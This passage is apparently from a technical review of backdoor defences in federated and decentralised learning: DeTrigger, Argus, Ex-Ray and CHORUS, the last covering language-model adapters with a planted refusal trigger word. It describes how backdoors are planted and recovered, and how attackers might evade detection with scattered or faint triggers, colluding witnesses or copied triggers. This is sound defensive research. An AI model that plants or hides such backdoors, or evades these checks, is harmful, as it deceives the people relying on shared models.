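Lee and colleagues save most of that time by using input gradients. An input gradient lists how quickly a model's output changes as each pixel changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it. For a clean image and a chosen label, the gradient shows which pixels, if changed, would move the model's output towards that label.

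Part of this push is specific to the image, and part of it recurs across images if the model contains a backdoor. Averaging over several images weakens the image-specific part and leaves the recurring part. Lee and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with ten participants, five of whom had planted a trigger in the top-left corner. For each model, they averaged the gradients over ten clean images, meaning images without the trigger. The trigger's four bars were visible in the averages from the five backdoored models and absent from the other five.

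In DeTrigger, a central server does this for each label of each model it receives. It keeps only the gradient entries that push towards the label, averages them over images, rescales the result and masks out everything below 0.5. It then writes the pattern into the remaining pixels of the test images, computes new gradients and repeats. The server also divides the model's scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. In one example, this cut the distance between the recovered trigger and the true one from 51.4 to 13.6.

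With $K$ labels and $C$ participants, the server ends up with $K \times C$ candidates. To pick out the suspicious ones, it measures how scattered each pattern is by its total variation,

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j}\big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\big),$$

which adds up the differences between adjacent pixels. A solid 3×3 block of ones on a background of zeros scores 12, as long as it does not touch the edge of the image. Nine separate single pixels score 36. Planted patches tend to be compact, so a low total variation counts as a warning.

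The warning is unreliable when participants' data differ. In a plot of 100 participants, some honest models fell below the threshold and some backdoored ones stayed above it, which Lee and colleagues attribute to differences in the data. The server therefore runs a second check on its validation set of 10 to 1,000 clean images covering all labels. It stamps each suspicious pattern on these images and clears the model if its predictions do not change to the target label. It then tries the confirmed triggers on the models that passed the first test, to catch backdoors that test missed.

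The validation set matters in both steps. With a single image, DeTrigger blocked only about 60% of the attack, and ten images improved this noticeably. The second check removes patterns that do not work, so if an honest model is so biased towards "horse" that a small pattern makes it classify the server's truck images as horses, the pattern passes and the model stays under suspicion.

DeTrigger reduces the harm from such mistakes by setting to zero the weights that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger and averaging in the rest of the model. Lee and colleagues chose this approach after a test in which only the attackers held images of the digits 7 to 9. Excluding the attackers' models cut accuracy on those digits to 37.5%, compared with 90.1% when the server averaged all the models. The paper's evidence that pruning does little harm to a wrongly flagged honest model is a plot of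 how one such model groups its images. It reports accuracy and attack success but no false positive rate, so the results do not show how often DeTrigger flags honest participants.

### How a node runs the search in Argus

A node in a decentralised network has only its own images to test with. In the Argus experiments, each node sets aside at most one image from each class it holds. Biswas and colleagues adapted DeTrigger's search to these conditions.

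When node $i$ examines the model $\theta$ from neighbour $j$, it goes through every possible target label $y$. For an image $x$ of another class $z$, it computes

$$g_y(x,z) = \nabla_x\big[f_\theta(x)_y - f_\theta(x)_z\big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)_y$ is the model's score for label $y$. With $y$ as "horse" and $z$ as "truck", this gradient shows which pixel changes would raise the horse score relative to the truck score. The node averages the gradients over its images of class $z$, rescales the average to the range from −1 to 1 and does the same for each other source class. It keeps the average with the most energy, meaning the strongest overall, as the starting trigger $\hat\tau^{(0)}$. A binary mask $m_y$ marks the pixels that the trigger may occupy.

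DeTrigger averages gradients to cancel out detail specific to individual images. With one image per class, each of these averages is a single gradient, so that detail remains.

The node then refines the trigger in a few steps:

$$\hat\tau^{(r+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-1,1]}\!\Big[\hat\tau^{(r)} - \tilde\eta\,\tanh\!\big(\nabla_{\hat\tau}\,\mathcal L_{CE}(f_\theta(x\oplus\hat\tau^{(r)}),\,y)\big)\Big]\odot m_y$$

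Here $\mathcal L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in $y$, so each step makes the trigger better at forcing that label. Tanh maps each gradient entry to a value between −1 and 1. With the step size $\tilde\eta = 0.2$, an entry of −3 raises its pixel by 0.199 and an entry of −0.1 raises it by 0.02. Clipping keeps pixel values between −1 and 1, and multiplying by $m_y$ erases anything outside the mask. Biswas and colleagues use five steps on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST and three on TinyImageNet, so a pixel can move by at most 1.0 in total on the first two datasets and 0.6 on TinyImageNet.

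Finally, the node stamps each refined trigger on its validation images and measures the attack success rate. It keeps the label with the highest rate. If that rate exceeds a threshold $\gamma = 0.5$, the node flags the update and stores the trigger as $\hat\tau^i_j$, the pattern that node $i$ found in node $j$'s model.

Biswas and colleagues describe this threshold as aggressively low. They could set it that low because the sender's other neighbours check each flagged update. Rejecting every flagged update without that check greatly reduces accuracy when participants' data differ.

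### Why an honest model yields a trigger

A linear classifier shows where false triggers come from. It computes each class's score as $s_c(x) = w_c\cdot x + b_c$, where $w_c$ holds one weight per pixel and $b_c$ is the bias. Take an image of a truck that the model classifies correctly. Its margin over "horse" is

$$M = s_{\text{truck}}(x) - s_{\text{horse}}(x).$$

Adding a change $\delta$ to the image raises the horse score relative to the truck score by $(w_{\text{horse}} - w_{\text{truck}})\cdot\delta$, and the answer flips once this reaches $M$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the shortest change that flips the answer has length

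$$\lVert\delta\rVert = \frac{M}{\lVert w_{\text{horse}} - w_{\text{truck}}\rVert}$$

and points in the direction of $w_{\text{horse}} - w_{\text{truck}}$. If the weight difference has length 2 and the margin is 4, the change has length 2.0. If the margin is 1, the length is 0.5.

Skewed data can shrink the margin in this way without any attack. In the horse-heavy node from earlier, the first training step raised the horse bias by 0.41η but the truck bias by only 0.03η, which reduced the margin of every truck image by 0.38η. Once bias shifts have reduced a margin from 4 to 1, a quarter of the original change is enough to make the model classify a truck as a horse.

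A trigger has to work on many images at once, and a single pattern can do this in the skewed model. Suppose truck margins are spread evenly between 2 and 6 in a model trained on balanced data. A pattern of length 1.0 in the direction above lowers every margin by 2, so it flips no trucks. In the skewed model, the same margins run from −1 to 3. The model already misclassifies the trucks with margins below zero, and the pattern flips two-thirds of the rest, those with margins under 2. That passes the Argus threshold of 0.5 even though the node that sent the model is honest.

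A planted backdoor and an honest model trained on skewed data can yield triggers of the same size. If the attacker's training gives the horse class large weights on the corner pixels, so that the weight difference on those pixels alone has length 8, a corner patch of length 0.5 overcomes a margin of 4. An honest model with a margin of 1 and a weight difference of length 2 also yields a trigger of length 0.5. The trigger's shape can still distinguish the two cases, because the attacker's pattern occupies the corner, while the honest model's trigger follows the weight difference across the image.

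The linear model's gradient is the same for every image, so any two neighbours who searched it would recover the same false trigger. But a deep network's gradient depends on the image, and each neighbour searches with different images. Biswas and colleagues found that when different neighbours search the same honest model, the false triggers they recover tend to look like unrelated noise. Argus relies on this when it compares the triggers.

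The small validation set is a second cause of false triggers. A node with one image from each of ten classes tests a candidate trigger for "horse" on the nine images from other classes. Suppose each candidate would flip 30% of images in a large sample. It would then flip at least five of the nine about 10% of the time. The node tries all ten labels and keeps the best result, so if the results were independent, at least one candidate would pass a threshold of five about 65% of the time. They are not fully independent, because the node reuses the same few images across labels. The measured flip rate is also too high, because the node refines and tests each trigger on the same images.

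A node with skewed data has even fewer images to test with. The node with mostly horses holds images of eight classes, so it tests a "horse" trigger on seven images, one from each of the other classes, and four flips are enough for a flag. Some of those images may show classes that are rare in the sender's data, and the sender's model tends to have small margins on them.

### Triggers in models trained on clean data

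Models trained on clean and balanced data can contain triggers too. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a 25×25-pixel patch that made a publicly available image classifier, trained without any attack, classify 78% of its hummingbird images as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eye and beak. They call such patterns natural triggers and argue that these are inevitable, since pasting a junco photograph over 80% of any image would very likely make a model classify it as a junco, and a natural trigger is a smaller version of the same thing.

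Liu and colleagues studied the problem at scale with models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In each round, competitors must find the backdoored models in a large mix of clean and backdoored ones. The second-round models classified synthetic traffic signs, some of which differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The scanner ABS, which works on the same principle as Neural Cleanse, examined one clean model whose classes included two kinds of blue octagon. It returned a small patch resembling the target class's central symbol and wrongly reported a backdoor.

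Limiting the search to small patches helps only somewhat, because planted triggers in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. With the limit at 3,200, ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models as backdoored.

Ex-Ray, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, checks whether a trigger consists of the features that ordinarily separate the two classes. It works on the outputs of one of the network's inner layers. For a victim class $V$ and a target class $T$, it finds the smallest set of these outputs that makes the classes trade places when their values are exchanged. A victim image with the target's values must become $T$, and a target image with the victim's values must become $V$. The result is a mask $M_1$ with a value from 0 to 1 for each output. The method then repeats the search between victim images and the same images with the trigger stamped on them, which gives $M_2$.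 It classes the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum\min(M_1, M_2) > \beta\cdot\min\Big(\sum M_1,\ \sum M_2\Big),$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has five outputs and $M_1 = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5)$ separates the two kinds of sign. A trigger with $M_2 = (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0)$ overlaps with $M_1$ by 1.5, the full total of the smaller mask, so the trigger is natural. A trigger with $M_2 = (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5)$ overlaps by 0.5 out of 2.5, or a fifth, and looks planted. Because the masks are not always reliable, Ex-Ray also treats a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other in the exchange.

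The table shows the results for models with polygon-shaped triggers. Liu and colleagues gave ABS generous size limits so that it would miss few real triggers.

| TrojAI round | Clean images provided | Clean models accused, ABS alone | Clean models accused, with Ex-Ray | Backdoored models found, ABS alone | Backdoored models found, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10–20 | 39% | 3% | 92% | 72% |
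| 3 | 10–20 | 41% | 9% | 93% | 79% |
| 4 | 2–5 | 70% | 11% | 96% | 73% |

Ex-Ray removes most of the false alarms, but it also wrongly clears between a seventh and a quarter of the backdoored models that ABS had found. That tradeoff is good for someone choosing among downloaded models, but less attractive in a network where one undetected attacker can reach everyone.

Liu and colleagues attribute the high false alarm rate in the fourth round to the small number of clean images, which makes it easy to find a meaningless pattern that happens to work on all of them. The rounds differ in other ways, including the size limit and the kinds of trigger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of images. It still suggests that Argus nodes, with one image per class, work in about the hardest conditions for this kind of search.

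*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao et al., 2022) extended the finding beyond patches. It defines a natural backdoor as any fixed transformation that makes a normally trained model misclassify an image people would still recognise. For most kinds of planted backdoor, it reports widespread natural equivalents in models nobody had tampered with, including some text models.

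Natural triggers could mislead Argus because they come from the classes themselves. If "horse" and "deer" differ mainly in a few pixels around the head, two neighbours could each recover a matching head-shaped patch from the same honest model. Comparing the neighbours' patterns would not remove this error, because the comparison filters out only noise that depends on each examiner's images. Nodes could not easily add Ex-Ray to catch these cases, because it needs clean images of both classes and a node with skewed data may have none from one of them.

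### Which triggers the search misses

Biswas and colleagues tested Argus on eight patch-like triggers in their standard setting. The table gives the attack success rate that remained under the full defence, which includes the check with other neighbours.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom right, 1×1 | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Bottom right, 3×3 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Bottom right, 5×5 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
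| Top right, 3×3 | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Top, left of centre, 1×1 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Centre, 3×3 | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| Two separate lines, 3×3 | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| Centre cross, 5×5 | 13.1% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10 the success rate varied with the trigger's position and shape, but missed detections do not explain all of the variation. The centre cross had the highest success rate, yet nodes rejected 99.3% of the malicious updates carrying it, compared with 85.0% for the centre square. A patch in the middle of a photograph covers part of the object, so some images may change to the target label without a backdoor. Biswas and colleagues do not report oracle figures for these triggers, which would have shown how large this effect is, or the spread across repeated runs.

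Lee and colleagues measured how closely the recovered pattern matched the planted one, also with eight triggers on CIFAR-10. The average error was 6.6 to 10.0 for solid squares and 12.4 to 14.6 for separate bars and a cross. DeTrigger still removed at least 98% of the attack's effect in every case, because a pattern need not match the planted one exactly to activate the same weights. The match was poorest on 96×96-pixel photographs with a deeper network, where the trigger was hard to see in the recovered pattern. Lee and colleagues also note that an attacker could evade the total variation test with a deliberately scattered trigger. Argus drops that test and relies on the success rate.

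The search does not cover the semantic backdoors mentioned earlier, because a feature such as a car's colour has no fixed set of pixels to recover. The car may appear anywhere in the image and at any size. Liu and colleagues describe a face recognition model whose trigger was two particular people appearing in the same picture. Neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS can detect such an attack, since the search would need a size limit so large that it would flag too many clean models. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) studies semantics-aware backdoors in federated learning, and *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) studies an attack that adds no trigger to the input.

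### The cost of searching every update

The search accounts for nearly all the extra time that Argus needs. In each round a node takes about

$$|N(i)|\cdot K\cdot R$$

gradient steps over its validation images, where $|N(i)|$ is the number of neighbours, $K$ the number of classes and $R$ the number of refinement steps. With three neighbours, that comes to 150 steps on CIFAR-10, 930 on FEMNIST and 1,800 on TinyImageNet. Ordinary training takes 5, 15 and 60 steps per round on the same datasets. Each search step also covers more images when there are more classes, since the validation set has one image per class.

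Biswas and colleagues measured how long a round takes with and without Argus:

| Dataset | Classes | No defence | Argus | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62 | 21.1 s | 77.4 s | 3.7× |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 32.5 s | 291.6 s | 9.0× |

Over the full 160 rounds on TinyImageNet, this increases the running time from about an hour and a half to about 13 hours. Searching for triggers accounts for more than 90% of the added time. The extra communication is negligible because a trigger is tiny compared with a model.

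The search time depends on how many neighbours a node has, but not on how many nodes the network has or how much data each one holds. If all 16 nodes were connected to one another, each would examine 15 models instead of three, and the search would take five times as long. When a node permanently excludes a neighbour, its search gets shorter because it no longer examines that neighbour's models.

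The slowdown looks worse in these tests because nodes do little training between exchanges. The search on TinyImageNet adds about 259 seconds whatever the training load. If the basic round took ten times as long, at 325 seconds, the search would make it 1.8 times as long instead of nine times.

Biswas and colleagues suggest several ways to save time or computation that they have not yet tested. The searches for different target labels are independent, so a node could run them on several processors, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. A node could also concentrate on a label it has already flagged and check the others only occasionally, since an attacker who switched targets would have to go through the slow process of planting a new backdoor from scratch. On TinyImageNet, searching roughly one label instead of 200 could cut the main computation by up to a factor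 of 100. When no attacker is present, a node could search thoroughly early in training, while models change quickly, and less often later.

Concentrating the search on flagged labels would be riskier when neighbours' data differ. Honest neighbours with many horse images could keep "horse" under suspicion for many rounds, and the node would search mostly for horse triggers while an attacker planted a backdoor for another label. Occasional checks of the other labels would still catch that backdoor, but later. Waiting for other neighbours to confirm a trigger before narrowing the search would reduce this risk.

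## Asking the sender's other neighbours to confirm

A node that recovers a candidate trigger cannot tell from its own search whether the sender planted it. In Argus, the node checks with the sender's other neighbours, called witnesses, which have received the same model and searched it with their own images. Biswas and colleagues expect every search of a backdoored model to return roughly the same pattern, and searches of a clean model to return patterns that differ.

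### Why planted patterns repeat

A backdoor is in the sender's parameters, and every neighbour receives the same ones. If a patch in the corner of an image triggers the label "horse", neighbours who search for pixels that push an image towards "horse" will find a strong response in the corner, whether their images show trucks or cats. A false trigger depends largely on the neighbour's own images, so another neighbour finds a different pattern.

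A simplified model shows how this produces agreement. Write the pattern that node $i$ recovers as

$$v_i = s\,u + n_i,$$

where $u$ is a pattern of length 1 that the model itself contains, $s$ is its strength, and $n_i$ is noise of length $\sigma$ that comes from the examiner's images. Independent noise patterns with thousands of entries are almost at right angles, so the cosine similarity between two examiners' patterns is about

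$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With σ = 1, a backdoor of strength 3 gives a similarity of 0.9 and one of strength 1 gives 0.5. If the model contains no common pattern, $s$ is zero and so is the similarity.

Under this model, the cross-check can fail in two ways. The head-shaped natural trigger from the previous section is a common pattern in an honest model, so $s$ is above zero and the examiners agree on it. Examiners with very similar images would also have similar noise, so they could agree on a false trigger. Argus therefore needs the neighbours' data to differ, even though such differences also cause the false alarms that the cross-check is meant to catch.

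### One query, step by step

Suppose node $i$ has just received a model from sender $j$.

1. Node $i$ searches the model for a trigger. If the best candidate works on no more than half of its validation images, it accepts the update without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise it flags the update and sends a query about $j$ to each of $j$'s other neighbours.
3. Each witness replies either that it found nothing suspicious or that it did, and in the second case it includes its own recovered trigger.
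4. Node $i$ compares each returned trigger with its own and counts those that are similar enough. The next section explains the comparison.
5. If the count reaches the confirmation number κ, node $i$ rejects the update. If not, it averages the model in as usual.

In symbols, node $i$ rejects a flagged update when

$$\big|\{\,k \in N(j)\setminus\{i\} \;:\; \text{sim}(\hat\tau^i_j,\hat\tau^k_j) > \xi\,\}\big| \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

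where $N(j)$ is the set of $j$'s neighbours, $\hat\tau^k_j$ is the trigger that node $k$ found in $j$'s model, and ξ is the similarity threshold. Most of the tests use κ = 1, so a single matching witness is enough.

To send the query, node $i$ has to know who $j$'s neighbours are, so every node needs a map of the network two links out. The map cannot safely come from $j$, since a malicious sender could list only its accomplices. A witness that has permanently excluded $j$ no longer searches $j$'s models, but it keeps the last confirmed trigger so that it can still answer.

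### A malicious sender and an honest one

Suppose node A has three neighbours, M, H and F. M is an attacker whose other neighbours are B and C. H is honest, holds mostly horse pictures, and has D and E as its other neighbours. In one round, A flags the updates from both M and H because it found a pattern in each model that makes the model classify most of A's validation images as horses.

A first asks B and C about M. B has found a bright square in the bottom-right corner that matches A's to within about a pixel. C's search missed the backdoor, so C replies that it found nothing. Since κ = 1, A rejects M's update on B's answer alone.

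A then asks D and E about H. D also flagged H's model, but the pattern it found is a scatter of pixels along the left edge, while A's is near the middle. E found nothing. Since neither found A's pattern, A accepts H's update and keeps what H has learnt about horses.

B asks A and C about M in the same way and rejects M's update too. C flagged nothing, so it never asks, and it averages M's model into its own with a weight of one quarter. A and B have the evidence that would have warned C, but under this rule witnesses can only confirm a suspicion a node already has. The rule can therefore remove a node's false alarms but not its misses. A false flag usually leads only to an extra query, while a missed backdoor enters the node's model.

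### What a dishonest witness can do

Suppose B is M's accomplice. When A asks about M, B replies that it found nothing. A cannot tell this from an honest miss, so it must rely on C, and if C also missed the backdoor, A accepts M's update. B could achieve the same result by not replying, because A counts only matching triggers.

A dishonest witness can also accuse an honest node. Suppose D is malicious and wants A to reject H. D replies that H's model is suspicious and attaches a trigger. The lie works only if A has already flagged H and D's trigger resembles the one A found. Uneven data often cause A to flag an honest node, but a made-up trigger will rarely resemble A's.

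In the Argus tests, attackers clear one another in every reply and answer every query about an honest node with a random trigger. Biswas and colleagues did not test an accuser that tries to guess what the asking node has found. Such an accuser could do better. D could search H's model with many images and return the part of the pattern that depends least on any single image. As a neighbour of H, D is also entitled to query A about H, and A's honest reply contains the trigger that D needs to copy.

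Copying would be easy to prevent. Before anyone reveals a trigger, each node could send the others a hash of its own, a short fingerprint that changes if the trigger changes. A trigger that did not match its earlier hash would not count. This would not stop an accuser that guesses well without seeing A's answer.

### Choosing how many witnesses must agree

Raising κ makes both accusation and detection harder. The table shows the effect, using invented probabilities, for a sender with three neighbours, one of which has flagged the update and asks the other two to confirm. Each honest witness returns a matching trigger 90% of the time if the sender is malicious and 2% of the time if the sender is honest. The dishonest witness reports no matching trigger when the sender is an accomplice and returns a perfect copy of the asking node's trigger when the sender is honest.

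| Witnesses | κ | Flagged malicious updates rejected | Flagged honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 99% | 4% |
| Both honest | 2 | 81% | 0.04% |
| One honest, one dishonest | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| One honest, one dishonest | 2 | 0% | 2% |

When a sender has only three neighbours, no value of κ protects against both false confirmations and withheld ones. With κ = 1, one skilful malicious neighbour can get any flagged honest update rejected, and with κ = 2, one malicious neighbour that stays silent lets every malicious update through.

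A short count shows how many neighbours would be enough. To reject a malicious update without help from liars, an honest node needs κ honest witnesses besides itself, so each sender must have at least κ + 1 honest neighbours. Biswas and colleagues make this a condition of the method. To withstand perfect copies, κ must also exceed the number of dishonest neighbours. If every node has $d$ neighbours and at most $b$ of them are dishonest, the smallest safe choice is κ = $b$ + 1. The sender then needs $b$ + 2 honest neighbours, and so

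$$d \ge 2b+2.$$

A node with one dishonest neighbour needs at least four neighbours, and a node with two needs six. Nodes in the standard Argus test have three, so the test can show that κ = 1 resists silent accomplices and random accusations, but it has no margin against an accuser that copies.

### Tests with more attackers and other networks

Biswas and colleagues found that the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at or below 6.5% throughout their single-seed series with one to five attackers.

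The attackers' positions matter as well as their number. With κ = 1, an attacker is dangerous when it has exactly one honest neighbour, because that neighbour will find nobody to confirm its suspicion. This cannot happen with only two attackers in a network where each node has three neighbours. If attackers are placed at random among 16 such nodes, the chance that a given attacker has exactly one honest neighbour is 2.9% with three attackers and 14.5% with five.

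The same paper compares three kinds of network, all on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5. In the random network, pairs of nodes are linked by chance, so some nodes have more neighbours than others.

| Network | Nodes | Attackers | κ | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours each | 16 | 2 | 1 | 82.8% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Random | 32 | 3 | 1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
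| Every node linked to every other | 8 | 4 | 3 | 16.4% | 0.0% | 26.0% |

The fully connected network has the most links and the worst result. Each attacker's seven neighbours there are three accomplices and four honest nodes, exactly the κ + 1 honest neighbours required when κ = 3. An honest node rejects a malicious update only if it flags the update itself and all three other honest nodes return a matching trigger. If each of the four searches succeeded independently 64% of the time, all four would succeed about 17% of the time, close to the measured rejection rate of 16.4%. With κ = 1 and the same success rate, the node would reject about 61% of malicious updates. The condition guarantees enough honest nodes to confirm a trigger, but when there are only κ + 1 of them, they must all find it in the same round.

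No honest update was rejected in this network, but the accusers sent random triggers. An honest sender there has all four attackers as neighbours, so if they had all sent the same trigger, the four matching copies would have exceeded κ = 3.

Breaking the condition outright does more damage in some networks than in others. In one test, an honest node next to an attacker had no honest witness, and it picked up the backdoor. The attack success rate averaged over honest nodes was 15.8%, compared with 72.4% for the undefended network in the main comparison. The infected node kept training honestly, but its model contained the trigger. Its neighbours could find the trigger and confirm it with one another, so they rejected the node's updates and kept the backdoor from spreading further.

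The result was worse on a ring, where each node has only two neighbours. If two attackers sit next to each other, each has one honest neighbour, which can ask only the other attacker for confirmation. The attack success rate reached 48.5% at these two exposed nodes and 5.7% elsewhere. Checking with witnesses can't account for all of the protection elsewhere, because the next honest node along the ring can ask only the attacker about the exposed node, and a lying attacker will not return a matching trigger. The backdoor probably also weakened as nodes averaged it with clean models and kept training on their own data.

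Averaging the two ring figures over 14 honest nodes would give about 12%, a poor measure of the attack's effect on the nodes next to the attackers. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) instead reports the highest attack success rate at any honest node. It compares 13 defences in decentralised networks, by default with 20 nodes, ten neighbours each and 15% of the nodes malicious. Some of its attackers optimise their triggers during training, whereas the Argus attackers use patches chosen by hand. Bouchiha and colleagues found that defences failed even at 15% malicious nodes, especially when the data were uneven, and that the same defence could do well in one network shape and badly in another. Argus was not among the 13, so its results across network shapes still come only from its designers, whose tables give no spread across repeated runs.

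### Attackers who try to break the agreement

An attacker who knows the method might try to make honest neighbours recover different patterns. Using a different trigger at each malicious node wouldn't work, because the witnesses for one sender all examine that sender's model. The attacker could instead plant a backdoor so faint or ambiguous that searches of the same model disagree. This means lowering $s$ in the simplified model above, and Biswas and colleagues argue that such a backdoor would also work less well on its intended victims.

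When attackers changed their trigger every round, Argus reduced the attack success rate from 49.7% with no defence to 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the oracle. It rejected 72.9% of malicious updates and 1.2% of honest ones. Detection was lower than for the fixed trigger in the table above, but this did not make the attack more successful. All the witnesses search the model from the same round, so they can agree on that round's trigger even if it differs from the last one. The attacker also has to teach the model a new trigger each round.

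A malicious sender could defeat the comparison more directly by sending each neighbour a different model with a different trigger. Biswas and colleagues suggest that nodes exchange a hash of the model they received from the sender. If two hashes differ, the neighbours did not receive the same model, and nobody has to compare triggers to find this out. The check adds little communication, as a hash is only a few dozen bytes. However, it gives a dishonest witness another way to accuse an honest sender, by reporting a false hash. Senders could prevent this by signing their models, so that a witness would have to produce a signed copy to prove that two versions exist.

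### Voting on language models

The same cooperation works when the models produce text, where there are no pixels to search. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORUS, a method from several of the designers of Argus. Participants adapt a common language model to their own documents by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and exchange only these. The attacker plants a word that makes the model refuse any request containing it.

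Each receiver of an adapter gives it prompts that include an example of a refused request and a word of the receiver's choosing. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more readily than a clean one, even if the word is not the attacker's trigger. The receiver records the share of prompts that the adapter refuses and exchanges this score with the other receivers. The receivers reject the adapter if more than half of the pooled scores exceed 25%. Unlike in Argus, a receiver whose own test missed the backdoor still rejects the adapter when the others outvote it, as C would have done with M's update in the earlier example.

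With three neighbours, a majority is two, matching the asking node plus one witness under κ = 1. With seven neighbours, it is four, as in the fully connected Argus test with κ = 3. A majority rule thus adjusts to the number of neighbours, but it works only if most honest receivers detect the backdoor and most of every node's neighbours are honest. The fully connected test would violate the second condition, since four of an honest node's seven neighbours are attackers.

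A second test in CHORUS depends less on trust. Each receiver tries to extract the refusal text that the sender's adapter has memorised, and the receivers pool the texts they find. Every receiver then runs each text through both the suspect adapter and its own, and compares how strongly they respond. A liar can add useless texts to the pool, which wastes some of the others' computing time, but it can't change what they measure. Argus nodes could similarly try a witness's trigger on the suspect model with their own images, which would help a node like C. But trying more patterns on an honest but skewed model would also raise the chance that one works by accident.

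CHORUS cut the attack success rate at the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2% and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. In the main setting, the vote alone missed 10% of the attacker's updates and the second test alone missed 8%, while the two together missed none. These figures are for a single attacker with no accomplice among the receivers to vote for it, so they are better evidence that the tests work than that the vote resists lying receivers.

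### What the nodes exchange

The queries add little traffic. A full-colour trigger for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers and takes about 12 kilobytes at four bytes each, while a model takes about 20 megabytes. A node with three neighbours receives at most six queries per round, two about each neighbour, so replying to all six with a trigger takes about 74 kilobytes.

Biswas and colleagues measured the data a node sends per round with and without Argus:

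| Dataset | No defence | Argus | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.25 MB | 59.32 MB | 0.12% |
| FEMNIST | 20.28 MB | 20.28 MB | Below rounding |
| TinyImageNet | 135.37 MB | 135.38 MB | 0.01% |

As the network gets denser, the number of queries grows faster than the number of models sent. A node with $d$ neighbours sends $d$ models but may have to answer $d(d-1)$ queries. With 15 neighbours, that could be 210 replies, or about 2.6 megabytes on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 300 megabytes of models.

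The privacy risk is harder to judge, and Biswas and colleagues do not measure what a shared trigger reveals about a node's data. A node computes its trigger from gradients on at most one private image per class, so the trigger could retain traces of a single image. Direct neighbours already receive the node's whole model every round, which may reveal more. But the other node in a query may be two links away and never receive that model, so the trigger gives it new information. A malicious sender also chooses the model that its neighbours search for a trigger, and an accomplice can then ask them for what they found. Nodes could reveal less by sending only the strongest 5% of pixels (51 on CIFAR-10), since the comparison ignores the rest.

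## Deciding whether two recovered triggers match

In the earlier example, node A found a bright square in M's model and B found one about a pixel away. Two searches almost never return identical patterns, because they start from different images. The neighbour check therefore needs a measure that tolerates small differences and a threshold for how much two matching triggers can differ.

### Why subtracting pixels fails

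The obvious measure is squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose two 4×4 maps each have a 2×2 block of pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, with the second block shifted one column to the right. Two pixels are lit only in the first map and two only in the second, so the squared distance is 4, the same as between the first map and a blank one. By this measure, a trigger recovered one column out of place is no closer than a blank map, and one recovered two columns out of place is farther away, at 8.

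Background noise is a bigger problem. A CIFAR-10 trigger has 3,072 numbers, and a 3×3 patch in three colours accounts for 27 of them. If two neighbours both recover the patch perfectly at a value of 1, but their other 3,045 numbers contain independent noise of typical size 0.1, the noise alone gives a squared distance of about 61. Missing the patch altogether in one of the two triggers would add only 27.

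Biswas and colleagues therefore want a measure that responds to a trigger's spatial arrangement and largely ignores noise and overall strength. They also want to be able to choose the threshold without knowing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

### The Argus measure

Argus first reduces each trigger to a map with one number per pixel, its energy, by averaging over the $C$ colour channels:

$$E_{hw} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\hat\tau_{chw}$$

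The method keeps the $k$ pixels with the highest energy, about 5% of the image (51 pixels on CIFAR-10), and sets the rest to zero. This removes most of the noise and leaves the two maps with about the same number of nonzero pixels, however dense the original triggers were. A 3×3 patch accounts for at most 9 of the 51 pixels, so the rest are other pixels that the search happened to raise. As the formula is written, energy is a signed average over the three colours, so a pixel that the trigger darkens in all three has negative energy and is set to zero.

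Argus then compares the two maps by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that engineers use to judge how far a processed picture has departed from the original. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) describes it as the product of three terms, which compare the brightness, the contrast and the structure of two images within a small window. The usual short form merges the last two:

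$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab} + C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are the mean and variance of the first map within the window, $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are those of the second, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be bright in the same places. The constants are $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the largest energy in either map. Argus centres a window (11×11 pixels on CIFAR-10) on every pixel and averages the results.

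The score is 1 only if the two maps are identical, and it never falls below −1. *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the measure to scientific data, notes that when pixel values are non-negative, the score can be negative only if the covariance is negative, and that most scores in practice are positive.

The 4×4 maps show how it behaves when a single window covers the whole map. Each map has four of its 16 pixels lit, so its mean is 0.25 and its variance is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. The covariance is the share of pixels lit in both maps, minus 0.0625. For the block shifted by one column that share is 2/16, so the covariance is 0.0625 and the score is

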